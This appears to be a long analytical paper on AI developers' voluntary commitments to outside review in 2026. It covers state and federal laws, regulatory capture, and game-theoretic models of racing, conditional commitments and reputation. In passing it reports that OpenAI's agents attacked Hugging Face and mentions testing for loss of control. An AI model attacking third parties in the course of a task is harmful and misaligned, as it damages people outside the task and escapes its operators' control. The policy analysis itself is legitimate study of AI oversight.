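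Disclosure is the clearest case of a voluntary practice becoming a legal duty. In June 2025 Amodei called for a federal rule that would make developers publish how they test for dangers and guard against them. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that he pointed out Anthropic already did this and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies. He wanted a law because companies might lose their incentive to disclose as models became more powerful.

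Congress passed no such rule, but several states did. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that Anthropic helped pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and, in early 2026, SB 315 in Illinois. He classes all three as transparency laws, and describes an approach in which developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical incidents. An Anthropic summary with the same title notes that California and New York already required published safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities and risks. Anthropic wanted Congress to add regular work with independent evaluators.

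These laws require little of Anthropic beyond what it was already doing, but that doesn't mean its voluntary practice has become law unchanged. thezvi points out that the company wrote a compliance document for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a developer will, if necessary, give the state one document and follow another "for real".

Two other California bills dealt with outside review itself. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 explicitly offered developers legal protection in exchange for accepting review. If a state-approved private body certified a developer, the developer would have had a defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill, as introduced, would have forced a developer to admit a reviewer.

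### The call for a power to block

By June 2026, METR had published critical reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, but Anthropic could still release any model it liked. Amodei then asked for a law that would end this freedom. His essay proposes mandatory testing by a qualified third party in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in these areas, with protections against political favoritism. According to The Decoder, the accompanying framework would require at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and evaluators would be rated and assigned so that companies could not choose a lenient one.

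Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted President Trump's newly signed executive order to go further and require testing. An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days to review powerful models before release. According to PPC Land (2026), Trump delayed signing it after pushback from the industry, and the final version allowed 30 days. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, Fortune (2026) reports. The industry seems to have cut the review period by two thirds by objecting to it. None of the promises developers made later that year has brought a concession as easy to measure.

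OpenAI made its proposal for federal law eight days before Anthropic did. It included preemption, which means that a federal law would replace state laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the proposal described preemption in far more detail than the tests, danger thresholds and assessors the system would depend on. Preemption would greatly benefit a developer that would otherwise face different rules in many states. Anthropic wanted it only if the federal law was at least as strict as the state laws it replaced.

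### The White House accord

The White House accord of 29 September calls only for an outside auditor or evaluator, which is less than the embedded evaluators that Amodei and Altman had already promised. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

The threat model would predict these light terms. Two weeks earlier, Trump had dismissed calls for regulation and described the claim that AI will destroy the world as a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The House was also about to leave until after the midterm elections. If the probability of a federal law was only 0.05, the developer in the first example would have accepted no more than 5. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000)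 suggests that governments may use voluntary schemes as weak substitutes when political opposition rules out stronger measures. Much of the opposition in this case came from Trump, who also signed the agreement.

The accord could still give the companies influence over a later law. They agreed to meet and set standards, and the text, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress takes up that suggestion, the companies will already have written the standards that apply to them. This may be worth more to the developers than a few months without a statute.

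### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill was already in progress. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft under which the largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and that fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also give OpenAI the preemption it wanted by barring states for three years from regulating how companies build models.

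The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. No developer has voluntarily granted a reviewer that much power. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, according to Trahan's office, the bill would make the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois federal. The same article quotes no large developer opposing outside audits. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large developers and safety advocates supported auditing.

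The bill had not become law by 1 December, and its terms were moving away from what OpenAI had asked for. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict. She was also adding audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

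Between July and December, developers promised more outside review than ever before. If this had satisfied Congress, we would expect a softer bill. But Democrats also won both houses in November, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice. This made it easier to campaign for a law, and according to Maxwell and colleagues, voluntary restraint is least likely to prevent a law when campaigning for one is easy. The law firm still considers the scope and timing of any legislation uncertain, because the President's party no longer controls Congress.

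The rewritten bill is closer to Anthropic's position on preemption than to OpenAI's, so a change that reduces one developer's leverage can suit another.

### Amodei's November principles

Amodei's second pacing essay, published on 30 November, asks for stricter rules than his June framework did. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block those steps as well as a commercial release. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

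Anthropic had already taken some of these steps. METR's team was working inside the company, and Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. But it had not yet voluntarily given anyone outside the company the power to stop that training, even though Amodei is asking the government to impose such a check.

This could be a sensible way to forestall a ban, though it is an odd way to forestall regulation. Representative Greg Casar responded to the essay by promoting a bill he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed, which would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. A developer facing a 10 percent chance of a ban that would cost it 2,000 expects to lose 200, so it would gladly accept a mandate certain to cost it 100 if that removed the risk of a ban. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) notes that the essay appeared as Anthropic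 was preparing for Democratic control of Congress in January. Amodei says that risks he once considered distant have arrived, which would also lead him to ask for more regulation.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics see these requests as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. Stigler explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that a few companies with a lot at stake can organize more easily than millions of people with a little at stake each, so the companies can often obtain rules that keep newcomers out.

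Karpf believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that he has only ever supported regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage by requiring others to do the testing and auditing it already does. Blaze Media's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) makes a related argument from the political right: the expense of complying weighs less on a big company than on a start-up, and the big company also has more say over what the shared standards require. Hot Air objects to the likely reviewers, claiming that these safety organizations have close financial and personal ties to Anthropic.

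The worry about newcomers applies less to the federal bill, whose June draft reserved its heaviest duties for companies that had more than $500 million in annual revenue and had trained a frontier model. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as companies this would cover. A start-up would be free of those duties at least until its revenue passed the threshold. Even Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that warns against leaving the market to large incumbents, favors a national transparency standard, which *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) lists among the firm's nine priorities.

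Amodei also rejects two benefits that a company seeking regulatory capture would be expected to want. In passages quoted by thezvi, he writes that federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. His position contrasts with OpenAI's emphasis on preemption and with the legal defence in SB 813. The June framework's rules on evaluators address part of Hot Air's objection, but they would not cover the personal ties that Gyges describes.

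The charge fits the state transparency laws fairly well, since they required roughly what Anthropic was already doing. It fits the November principles less well, because a government that can stop a training run could stop one of Anthropic's. But capture can also happen after a law passes, when officials license evaluators and decide which tests count. A strict law could still be lenient in practice if people from the developers, or from organizations close to them, write its details. Karpf would rather have existing agencies enforce existing law more aggressively, which would leave the companies fewer new rules to write.

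### What would show that a promise changed the law

Licensed auditors were already in the Obernolte–Trahan draft of 4 June, six days before Axios reported Amodei's call for mandatory testing and three months before he promised embedded evaluators, so neither statement can have put them there. Earlier voluntary cooperation is more likely to have influenced the draft, which would give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Broadband Breakfast describes the center, a Commerce Department office, as already working voluntarily with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Legislators may have found it easier to expand an office whose work the companies already accepted.

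Developers could also promise more because they expect a law, as in the threat model. Promises and laws would then appear together even if the promises had no effect on legislators. A separate event could also cause both. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the companies had a reason to invite reviewers in and Congress had a reason to regulate, regardless of what each expected the other to do.

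Maxwell and colleagues could compare 50 states with different levels of environmental activism. A similar test for AI would need places where developers had promised different amounts of review, but the main promises of 2026 applied nationwide. That leaves evidence from the legislative process, such as successive drafts, records of meetings with lobbyists, and legislators' own explanations of their votes. If Trahan or her colleagues removed the power to suspend development and cited the embedded evaluators as the reason, that would be good evidence that the promise had prevented a stricter law. If they instead copied the terms of METR's access at Anthropic into the bill, that would suggest they had learned from the voluntary scheme what they could require.

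## Whether rivals follow a developer that binds itself or overtake it

A voluntary commitment to external review binds only the company that makes it, unlike a law, which would bind every developer it covered. While Anthropic waits for outsiders to examine its next model, OpenAI and Google are free to carry on and might take its customers. Amodei expects instead that responsible practices will spread from one company to the next, in which case the wait would hurt Anthropic less than it seems to.

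### Substitutes and complements

*Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), by Jeremy Bulow, John Geanakoplos and Paul Klemperer, introduced the terms economists use for this problem. Firms' choices are strategic substitutes when a change by one firm gives the others a reason to move in the opposite direction. If a steelmaker cuts its output, for example, the price of steel rises and its competitors have a reason to produce more. Choices are strategic complements when the others have a reason to move in the same direction, as when a petrol station raises its price and the station across the road can then raise its own without losing drivers.

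The speed of AI development could be a strategic substitute or a strategic complement. Suppose developer A considers binding itself to a review that delays each release by six weeks. If A and its rival B both keep their present pace, each earns 50. If A delays and B doesn't react, A earns 40. Both tables list A's payoff first. The first table shows speed as a strategic substitute.

| | B keeps its pace | B speeds up |
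|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its pace** | 50, 50 | 45, 42 |
| **A delays** | 40, 55 | 30, 60 |

While A keeps its pace, B has no reason to rush, because the expense would cut its payoff from 50 to 42. Once A delays, B can win customers who would have bought A's model, so rushing raises B's payoff from 55 to 60. A's payoff then falls from 50 to 30, twice the drop it would have had if B had not reacted.

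In the second table, speed is a strategic complement. B would also like more time to repair its model, but loses too much by taking it while A releases at full speed.

| | B keeps its pace | B slows down |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its pace** | 50, 50 | 58, 45 |
| **A delays** | 40, 55 | 47, 57 |

After A delays, B does better by slowing down too, getting 57 instead of 55. A gets 47, only 3 less than it would have without the delay. If the same promise also gained A 10 through better terms with customers and regulators, it would be worth making in the second case but not in the first.

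Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole drew strategic advice from this distinction in a 1984 paper. They call a firm that makes itself less aggressive a "fat cat", such as one with so many loyal customers that it has little reason to cut prices. This strategy is profitable when rivals respond by competing less aggressively too. If rivals would compete harder instead, they advise the firm to keep a "lean and hungry look" and avoid commitments that slow it down.

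Which table fits AI depends partly on how close the competitors are. Christopher Harris and John Vickers found in 1987 that competitors in a race try harder as the gap between them narrows. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports Amodei's estimate that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay could therefore turn a comfortable lead into a close contest, when a rival has the most reason to speed up.

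Whether rivals follow also depends on what they fear. The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which two players race for a prize that may not exist. In one outcome, both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other won't. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought. If that is right, a reviewer who publishes alarming findings about one company's models could make the others more willing to slow down, provided they believe their own models have the same problem.

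### A race in which nobody enforces anything

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a harsher contest in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A disaster gives every team a payoff of 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e, for enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

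Suppose team A is 0.3 ahead of team B, both know this, and e is 1, so B considers losing as bad as a disaster. B can win by choosing a safety level more than 0.3 below A's. To stay ahead, A must therefore keep its own level down to about 0.3, and the race ends in disaster 70 percent of the time. If A had bound itself to a level of 0.6, B would have won with a level just under 0.3, and the danger would have been about the same.

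The outcome changes if losing matters less to B. With e at 0.5, B gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by letting A win at a safety level of 0.6, and at most 0.3 by overtaking. A can then keep its promise and still win. The model has no penalty for cutting corners, so only A's lead and B's relative indifference to who wins protect A.

"Racing to the Precipice" finds that additional teams and greater enmity between them can both increase the danger. Surprisingly, it also finds that the danger grows when the teams know more about each other's capabilities. Published reviews may therefore add to the danger when they reveal a developer's capabilities to its rivals. For example, competitors could learn something about how far ahead Anthropic might be from METR's November assessment of how much AI was accelerating research there. But reviewers can also report on safeguards, which the model doesn't cover because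 its teams have no way to promise a level of safety and prove that they are keeping to it.

A slow developer also loses less in practice than in the model. The model's teams choose once and compete for a single prize, while an AI company that releases a product six weeks late loses some sales and can compete again with its next release. The model fits better if one company is about to automate its own research, because a small delay could then decide which company does so first.

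### Commitments with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds promises and punishment to a race of this kind. Two developers take many steps towards a large prize. At each step they either follow safety precautions, which cost money and take time, or skip them. A developer that skips them moves faster but risks a disaster that destroys its gains.

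In the paper's plotted examples, skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is above 78 percent, self-interest is enough to make developers careful. Below 33 percent, they are better off if everyone takes the risk. Between those levels, they would be better off if everyone were careful, but each is tempted to skip precautions. These thresholds reflect only the developers' own gains and losses. A disaster that also harmed the public would justify caution at much lower risk.

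In a rough version of the dilemma with a prize of 100 and a risk of 50 percent, two careful developers share the prize and get 50 each. If only one skips precautions, the careful developer gets nothing. The other can expect 75, because finishing earlier makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much in the model, or 150, and the risk halves that. If both skip precautions, each can expect 37.5. So if one developer promises to be careful whatever its rival does, the rival can expect 75 by skipping precautions but only 50 by taking them.

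In the version with commitments, developers can agree to be careful before they start, and the agreement holds only if both accept it. A developer that refuses may take risks without punishment. If a developer accepts and then cheats, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down, though a partner that does this also slows itself. Han and colleagues modelled a population of 100 developers that imitate successful strategies. In the dilemma zone, commitments with sanctions produced more safety than punishment alone. Unlike a blanket penalty, they also left developers free to take risks where this benefited both.

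The result depends on the sanctions. Developers in the model can sign the agreement and then ignore it, and without a penalty they would exploit every developer that kept its word. Only a handful of companies develop frontier AI, so there is also no large population in which a good strategy can spread. One AI company could not easily slow another down as a punishment, so a regulator that can delay a cheater's releases is closer to the institution in the model than Anthropic or OpenAI is.

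### "We will if they will"

The commitments that work in this model are conditional. Suppose developer A offers to be careful if B signs the same agreement, with a penalty of 30 for cheating, and says that it will otherwise skip precautions. B gets 50 if it signs and is careful, 75 − 30 = 45 if it signs and cheats, and 37.5 if it refuses. It signs because A would otherwise skip precautions, and it complies because of the penalty. If the penalty were only 20, B would get 55 by cheating, and the agreement would fail.

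A conditional promise also leaves a developer something to bargain with. If it binds itself whatever its rivals do, it has nothing left to offer them in return for their restraint. This extends to competitors the objection that a binding promise gives away leverage.

But conditions also create problems. The parties have to decide which rivals count. If the condition covers every capable developer in the world, one refusal releases all the others. The pause pledge that Anthropic loosened in February shows how a condition about competitors can release a company from its promise without the company doing anything. The parties also have to agree on what counts as matching. If Anthropic had made its embedded evaluators conditional on OpenAI doing the same, the two companies could now be arguing over whether OpenAI's narrower agreements met the condition. Finally, no commitment will take effect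 if every developer waits for the others to begin.

Amodei's September plan deals with the last problem by committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators unconditionally, while leaving limits on the pace of development to coordination among companies and later among governments. This division is sensible because admitting evaluators sets a developer back much less than a long delay, and because a conditional limit on pace needs someone who can tell whether the other side is keeping it. The New Indian Express compares such limits to the arms-control agreements that capped missiles, which satellites could count. But a data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from the outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the companies might see the difference, but only if every company admits them and gives them enough access.

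### What a rival can infer from restraint

A rival will slow down in response to a promise only if it believes the promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to destroy them, so that they don't attack first. Companies don't face a threat of war, but much of the reasoning also applies to a developer that wants its rivals to believe it will hold back.

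The paper builds on a distinction that the political scientist James Fearon drew in 1997 between tying one's hands, as a binding promise of review does, and sinking costs, which means taking on a cost now that can't be recovered whatever one does later. A training run that starts six weeks late is a sunk cost, since the company can't get the six weeks back. Tying one's hands works only if someone, such as a court or a public that cares, will punish a broken promise. Sunk costs need no enforcement, but they don't stop the company from racing later.

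Patell and Guest identify two reasons why either signal might fail. The first is that power shifts. If a developer expects to gain 1,000 by being the first to automate its research, and would lose 50 by breaking its promise, its rivals should expect it to break the promise. Rivals also learn little from a delay that loses the developer 20, because a ruthless developer would accept that loss to look harmless until it could gain the 1,000. The second reason is that intentions change. A government can get new leaders, and a company can get new shareholders, as Anthropic did when it listed its shares in November.

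The two authors also doubt that American voters would punish their leaders for breaking a promise to foreign adversaries if the United States gained from it. Customers might be just as forgiving of a developer that broke a promise to slow down and gave them a better model sooner. Employees and reviewers are more likely to object. The most reliable solution in the paper is to make the feared action difficult or impossible. For a developer, that would mean giving an outside body the power to block it.

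Their conclusions are less gloomy when the other side is uncertain. If an adversary doubts that overwhelming power is possible, or that the United States would want to use it, modest reassurance may be enough. The same would hold for an AI company unsure how close its competitor is to automated research. Modest reassurance could therefore be useful now and lose its value as AI gets closer to automating research.

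### Binding the partner as well

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a more hopeful result, in which regulated companies gain from the rules that bind them. But the two companies in their model are not rivals. One develops a general-purpose AI model and the other adapts it for a particular use. They agree on how to share the revenue, then decide in turn how much to invest.

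In a simple version where safety is the only quality, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, the two companies split the revenue evenly, and adding safety costs each company the square of the amount it adds. Each company then adds 1 unit. The product has a safety level of 2 and earns 8, and each company keeps 3 after costs.

Now a regulator requires the specialist to deliver a safety level of at least 1.8. The developer can add nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. Safety then falls from 2 to 1.8, although the rule was meant to raise it. The developer's profit rises to 3.6 and the specialist's falls to 0.36. In another example in the paper, with one developer and three specialists, a rule on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe.

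If the regulator instead makes the developer add at least 1.5 and requires a finished level of 3, each company adds 1.5 and keeps 3.75, so both are better off than without any rule. Without the rule, each adds too little because half the benefit goes to its partner. The rule is a commitment device, since neither company could otherwise trust the other to add more. The paper assumes strict penalties for breaking the rule, so this result also depends on enforcement.

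If only the developer in this example binds itself to add 1.5, the specialist still adds 1. The developer's profit falls from 3 to 2.75, while the specialist's rises from 3 to 4. A developer in this position should ask for a larger share of the revenue, and its leverage depends on whether it asks before or after making the promise. The example doesn't show that two competing developers would both gain from a common rule, because competitors take revenue from each other instead of sharing it.

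### Why a bound developer wants a law for everyone

Competitors can still disagree in a predictable way over a common rule. In the table where B speeds up, A's promise leaves A with 30 and B with 60. If a law then forces B to accept the same review and each ends up with 45, A gains 15 and B loses 15, so A will campaign for the law and B against it.

Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs. Suppose a review law adds $3 to a rival's cost of serving each customer, but only $1 for a developer that already has evaluators on site. If the law causes prices to rise by $2, that developer earns $1 more on every customer it keeps, so it would support the law even if it had no interest in safety.

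Anthropic's call for governments to require embedded evaluators everywhere fits this incentive. It also fits a sincere belief that one careful company is not enough, so we can't infer from the call alone which motive matters more. Competitors' reactions are better evidence of who would be disadvantaged. According to a column in The New Indian Express, a proposal for an industry self-regulator failed in August after the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, each telephoned President Trump. They objected that it would entrench the three leading developers. The column adds that requiring certificates for advanced models could lock in the companies' ranking at the time of adoption.

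If a rival expects a law to impose the same review on it in a year, it gains less from rushing now and may prefer to build its own review arrangements early. A unilateral promise is therefore less risky when legislation looks likely, and the company that makes the promise has good reason to keep asking for legislation.

### Pledges and matching in autumn 2026

Amodei published his pledge on 12 September. The fastest response was Altman's promise to match it, which thezvi dates to the same day. Alberto reports that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also supported the proposal, but mentions only Altman committing to admit evaluators. The New Indian Express dismisses the endorsements because none of them named a rate of progress, so the endorsers gave up nothing.

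That criticism of Musk and Hassabis is fair, but Altman promised something outsiders could check, and over the next two months they saw it narrow. According to Constantin, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles on 22 September that it wanted assessors to work to. Reuters reports that Anthropic's METR team started in October with six people, who had company hardware and office space. OpenAI announced its four assessors on 16 November.

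Critics said these narrow projects fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mother Jones cites METR's statement that it ideally needs access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions.

OpenAI describes the same facts more favourably. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access" to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. The company also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the programme as a beginning. But the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, offers assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". By saying "some", OpenAI concedes much of the critics' point. Its stronger defence is that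 the pilots could grow, and later agreements will show whether they do.

Anthropic didn't entirely meet the standard either, because its evaluators can't see the architecture of its models. The commitment "has not entirely survived contact with reality" at either company, according to thezvi, who thinks even a well-meaning company finds full access expensive and annoying because it has intellectual property to protect. Still, METR's access at Anthropic is much closer to an employee's than any access OpenAI has publicly agreed to.

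The events of that autumn are therefore evidence that a rival may respond to a developer's promise by adopting a weaker version of it. It is less clear that Anthropic's example caused OpenAI to act. Altman replied so quickly that Amodei's essay probably prompted the pledge, but the programme itself came after the White House accord, which OpenAI cites as a reason for it. ITPro concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, and notes that California sued the company in the week of the announcement over what the state's attorney general called a "loss of control" of its AI. OpenAI might have invited some assessors that autumn even if Anthropic had promised nothing.

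Rivals had not matched Anthropic's slowdown. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, which suggests that Hassabis's support for the September essay had little immediate effect on his company's schedule. The releases don't show that Google was exploiting Anthropic's restraint, because Anthropic didn't announce its training delay until 30 November.

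The November measures are a better test, because they place a heavier burden on Anthropic than evaluators do. Besides the delay, the company paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 employees from its main capabilities teams to alignment and security. The company also barred each newly trained model from research on its successor's capabilities for 14 days. Other developers are likely to slow down too if speed is a strategic complement, or to use the weeks Anthropic loses to gain customers if it is a strategic substitute. In early December it was still too soon to tell which they would do.

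### Racing to the top

Amodei hopes for what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be more responsible. His main example is recruitment. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He says he has sometimes seen something similar with customers and the media.

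Competition for staff can spread the practice without a court or regulator. Once Anthropic has it, rivals gain more from adopting it too, because candidates can compare employers. In the terms of the earlier tables, this competition makes good practices strategic complements. It could do the same for external review, because some of the most sought-after researchers care about it. For instance, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed publicly urged the company to keep its promise about evaluators.

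The evidence that rivals copy practices to compete for recruits comes from Amodei himself, who gives no figures and doesn't name the practices that spread. Thezvi likes the idea but suspects that candidates sometimes praise a practice because they want to seem a good fit for Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits. Recruitment also rewards practices that candidates can see, so a competitor may admit evaluators but not show them very much.

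A more serious objection is that the strategy speeds up the race it is meant to make safer. Amodei admits that a company in the lead does more to raise its rivals' standards but also accelerates the field. He says Anthropic has tried to manage this tension for six years and has made many mistakes. Thezvi replies that Anthropic induces its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers this a bad trade-off because he believes even the best current practices are inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still raise its rivals' standards somewhat.

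The race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives Amodei some support, because a team with a longer lead can take more safety precautions. But the teams in that model have their capabilities from the start, whereas Anthropic had to gain its lead by developing quickly, and its competitors also responded to that speed. A lead helps safety only if the company eventually uses it to slow down, as Anthropic began to do when it delayed its next training run. Whether this makes up for years of faster competition depends on how much the delay achieves and how much slower the field would otherwise have been, and no one has measured either.

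The greatest immediate risk to Anthropic's leverage may be a rival that makes the same promise but spends less on keeping it. Suppose Anthropic spends 10 on giving reviewers full access and gains 15 from customers' trust. If customers can't distinguish a thorough review from a limited one, a rival that spends 3 on a limited review also gains 15. The rival nets 12, while Anthropic nets 5. Apollo and Transluce negotiated the right to explain publicly what OpenAI would not let them examine. That right also protects Anthropic, because customers who read the explanations can see what Anthropic's more expensive review adds.

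## How repeated dealings change the result

Most of the bargaining models discussed so far cover a single negotiation. But AI developers release new models several times a year, sell to the same customers and answer to the same agencies, so a developer that breaks a promise will soon need the trust of the people it let down. Repeated dealings can therefore make a promise worth keeping even when no court would enforce it. They also give the other side time to learn how much the developer can concede, and to ask for more concessions.

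### How future losses enforce a promise

Suppose two developers promise each other that outside reviewers will examine every new model before its release. If both keep the promise, each earns 3 per round, where a round is one generation of models. A developer that secretly skips the review earns 5 per round while the other keeps the promise. Once both skip it, each earns 1. If either discovers that the other has cheated, both skip the review in every later round.

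In a single round, cheating pays. Over many rounds, the answer depends on the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a party values the next round relative to the present one. Keeping the promise forever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

If the other developer finds out after L rounds, the cheater earns 5 in each of those rounds and 1 in every round after them, which is worth

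(5(1 − δ^L) + δ^L) / (1 − δ)

Keeping the promise is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^L, or

δ^L ≥ 0.5

So δ must be at least 0.50 if detection takes one round, 0.71 if it takes two and 0.84 if it takes four.

If δ is 0.8, keeping the promise is worth 15. Cheating is worth 16.8 if the breach stays secret for four rounds, so a developer gains by breaking the promise. A reviewer who exposes the breach after one round reduces the value of cheating to 9, which removes the incentive to cheat. The reviewer doesn't need the power to block a release, because the other developer's reaction punishes the breach.

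Surprise inspections sustain a promise better than slow, predictable ones. If a reviewer has a fixed chance p of exposing a breach in any round, the promise holds when p is at least (1 − δ) / δ, which is 0.25 for a discount factor δ of 0.8. At that rate the reviewer takes four rounds on average to expose a breach, and the promise just holds. It would fail if exposure always took exactly four rounds, because being caught early hurts the cheater more than being caught equally late helps it. This favors letting evaluators inspect at any time over holding reviews on fixed dates.

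Reviewers also make mistakes. If there is a 10 percent chance each round that a false report ends the cooperation, the value of keeping the promise falls by a fifth for both developers, from 15 to about 12. That is still more than the 9 from cheating.

The relevant delay is the time between a breach and the other party learning of it. A reviewer who can report only to the developer under review doesn't shorten that delay. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before its assessors publish, which would lengthen it. Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its reports could not expose a breach involving them.

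The leading AI developers fit some of the conditions well, since there are few of them and they compete again every few months. But Amodei did not make his promise of evaluators conditional on Altman's, so it is unclear whether a breach by OpenAI would lead him to withdraw it. Reviewers inside two companies also can't do much to detect what a third company does. And outsiders can only guess at a developer's discount factor. A company that has just listed its shares may worry about the next quarter, while one whose managers expect most of the profits from AI to come later should be patient.

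Even if every condition holds, the promise may fail. If each developer expects the other to cheat, each does best by cheating, and both can keep getting a payoff of only 1 each round.

### How past conduct builds a reputation

In the 1970s, the economist Reinhard Selten showed that it is harder than it looks to justify expecting someone to stand firm because they have done so before. His example was a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one market after another. The same problem arises when a developer with a known number of customers has turned away three who wanted to skip the review and a fourth asks to do the same.

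Each customer in turn decides whether to press for delivery without a review. If the customer doesn't press, the developer earns 2 and the customer gains nothing extra. If the customer presses and the developer gives in, the customer gains 0.5 and the developer earns 0. If the developer refuses, they quarrel, and the customer loses 0.5 while the developer loses 1. The developer gives in to the last customer because there are no later customers to deter. The next-to-last customer knows that a refusal would not deter the last one, so it expects the developer to give in and presses too. The same reasoning extends back to the first customer.

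In practice, customers can't be sure what a developer wants or is free to do. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, allowed for a small chance that the party under pressure prefers to fight. Here, that could be the chance that the developer's charter forbids it to give in. A developer with no such charter then has a reason to act as if it had one.

Even a small chance that the developer is bound can deter customers from pressing it. A customer presses only if it thinks the chance of a refusal is below one half. If the developer then refuses, later customers should at least double the probability they give to its being bound, according to Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability. A probability of one in a thousand can double only about ten times before it reaches certainty. Kreps and Wilson conclude that if customers start with that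 probability and more than ten encounters remain, nobody presses, because the developer would surely refuse in order to protect its reputation. But if it gives in even once, everyone knows it was not bound, and every later customer presses.

The developer will hold firm only if it cares enough about later customers. With these payoffs, a developer with a discount factor below one third would give in to the first customer who pressed it.

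Kreps and Wilson credit Paul Milgrom with the point that reputation can work even if every customer knows the developer is free to give in, as long as each is unsure whether the others know it. Milgrom and John Roberts give the precise arguments in a companion article, *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982), which explores many of the same questions in more realistic settings.

In 1989 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine generalized the result. Suppose a very patient party deals with a long line of others, each of whom cares only about its own encounter. If they think there is any chance that the party is bound to the course of action it would most want to commit to, it can do nearly as well as if it had bound itself publicly. This weakens the argument that a policy is worthless in bargaining if the company can rewrite it. A developer may stick to a revisable policy because one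 exception would lead every later customer to ask for another.

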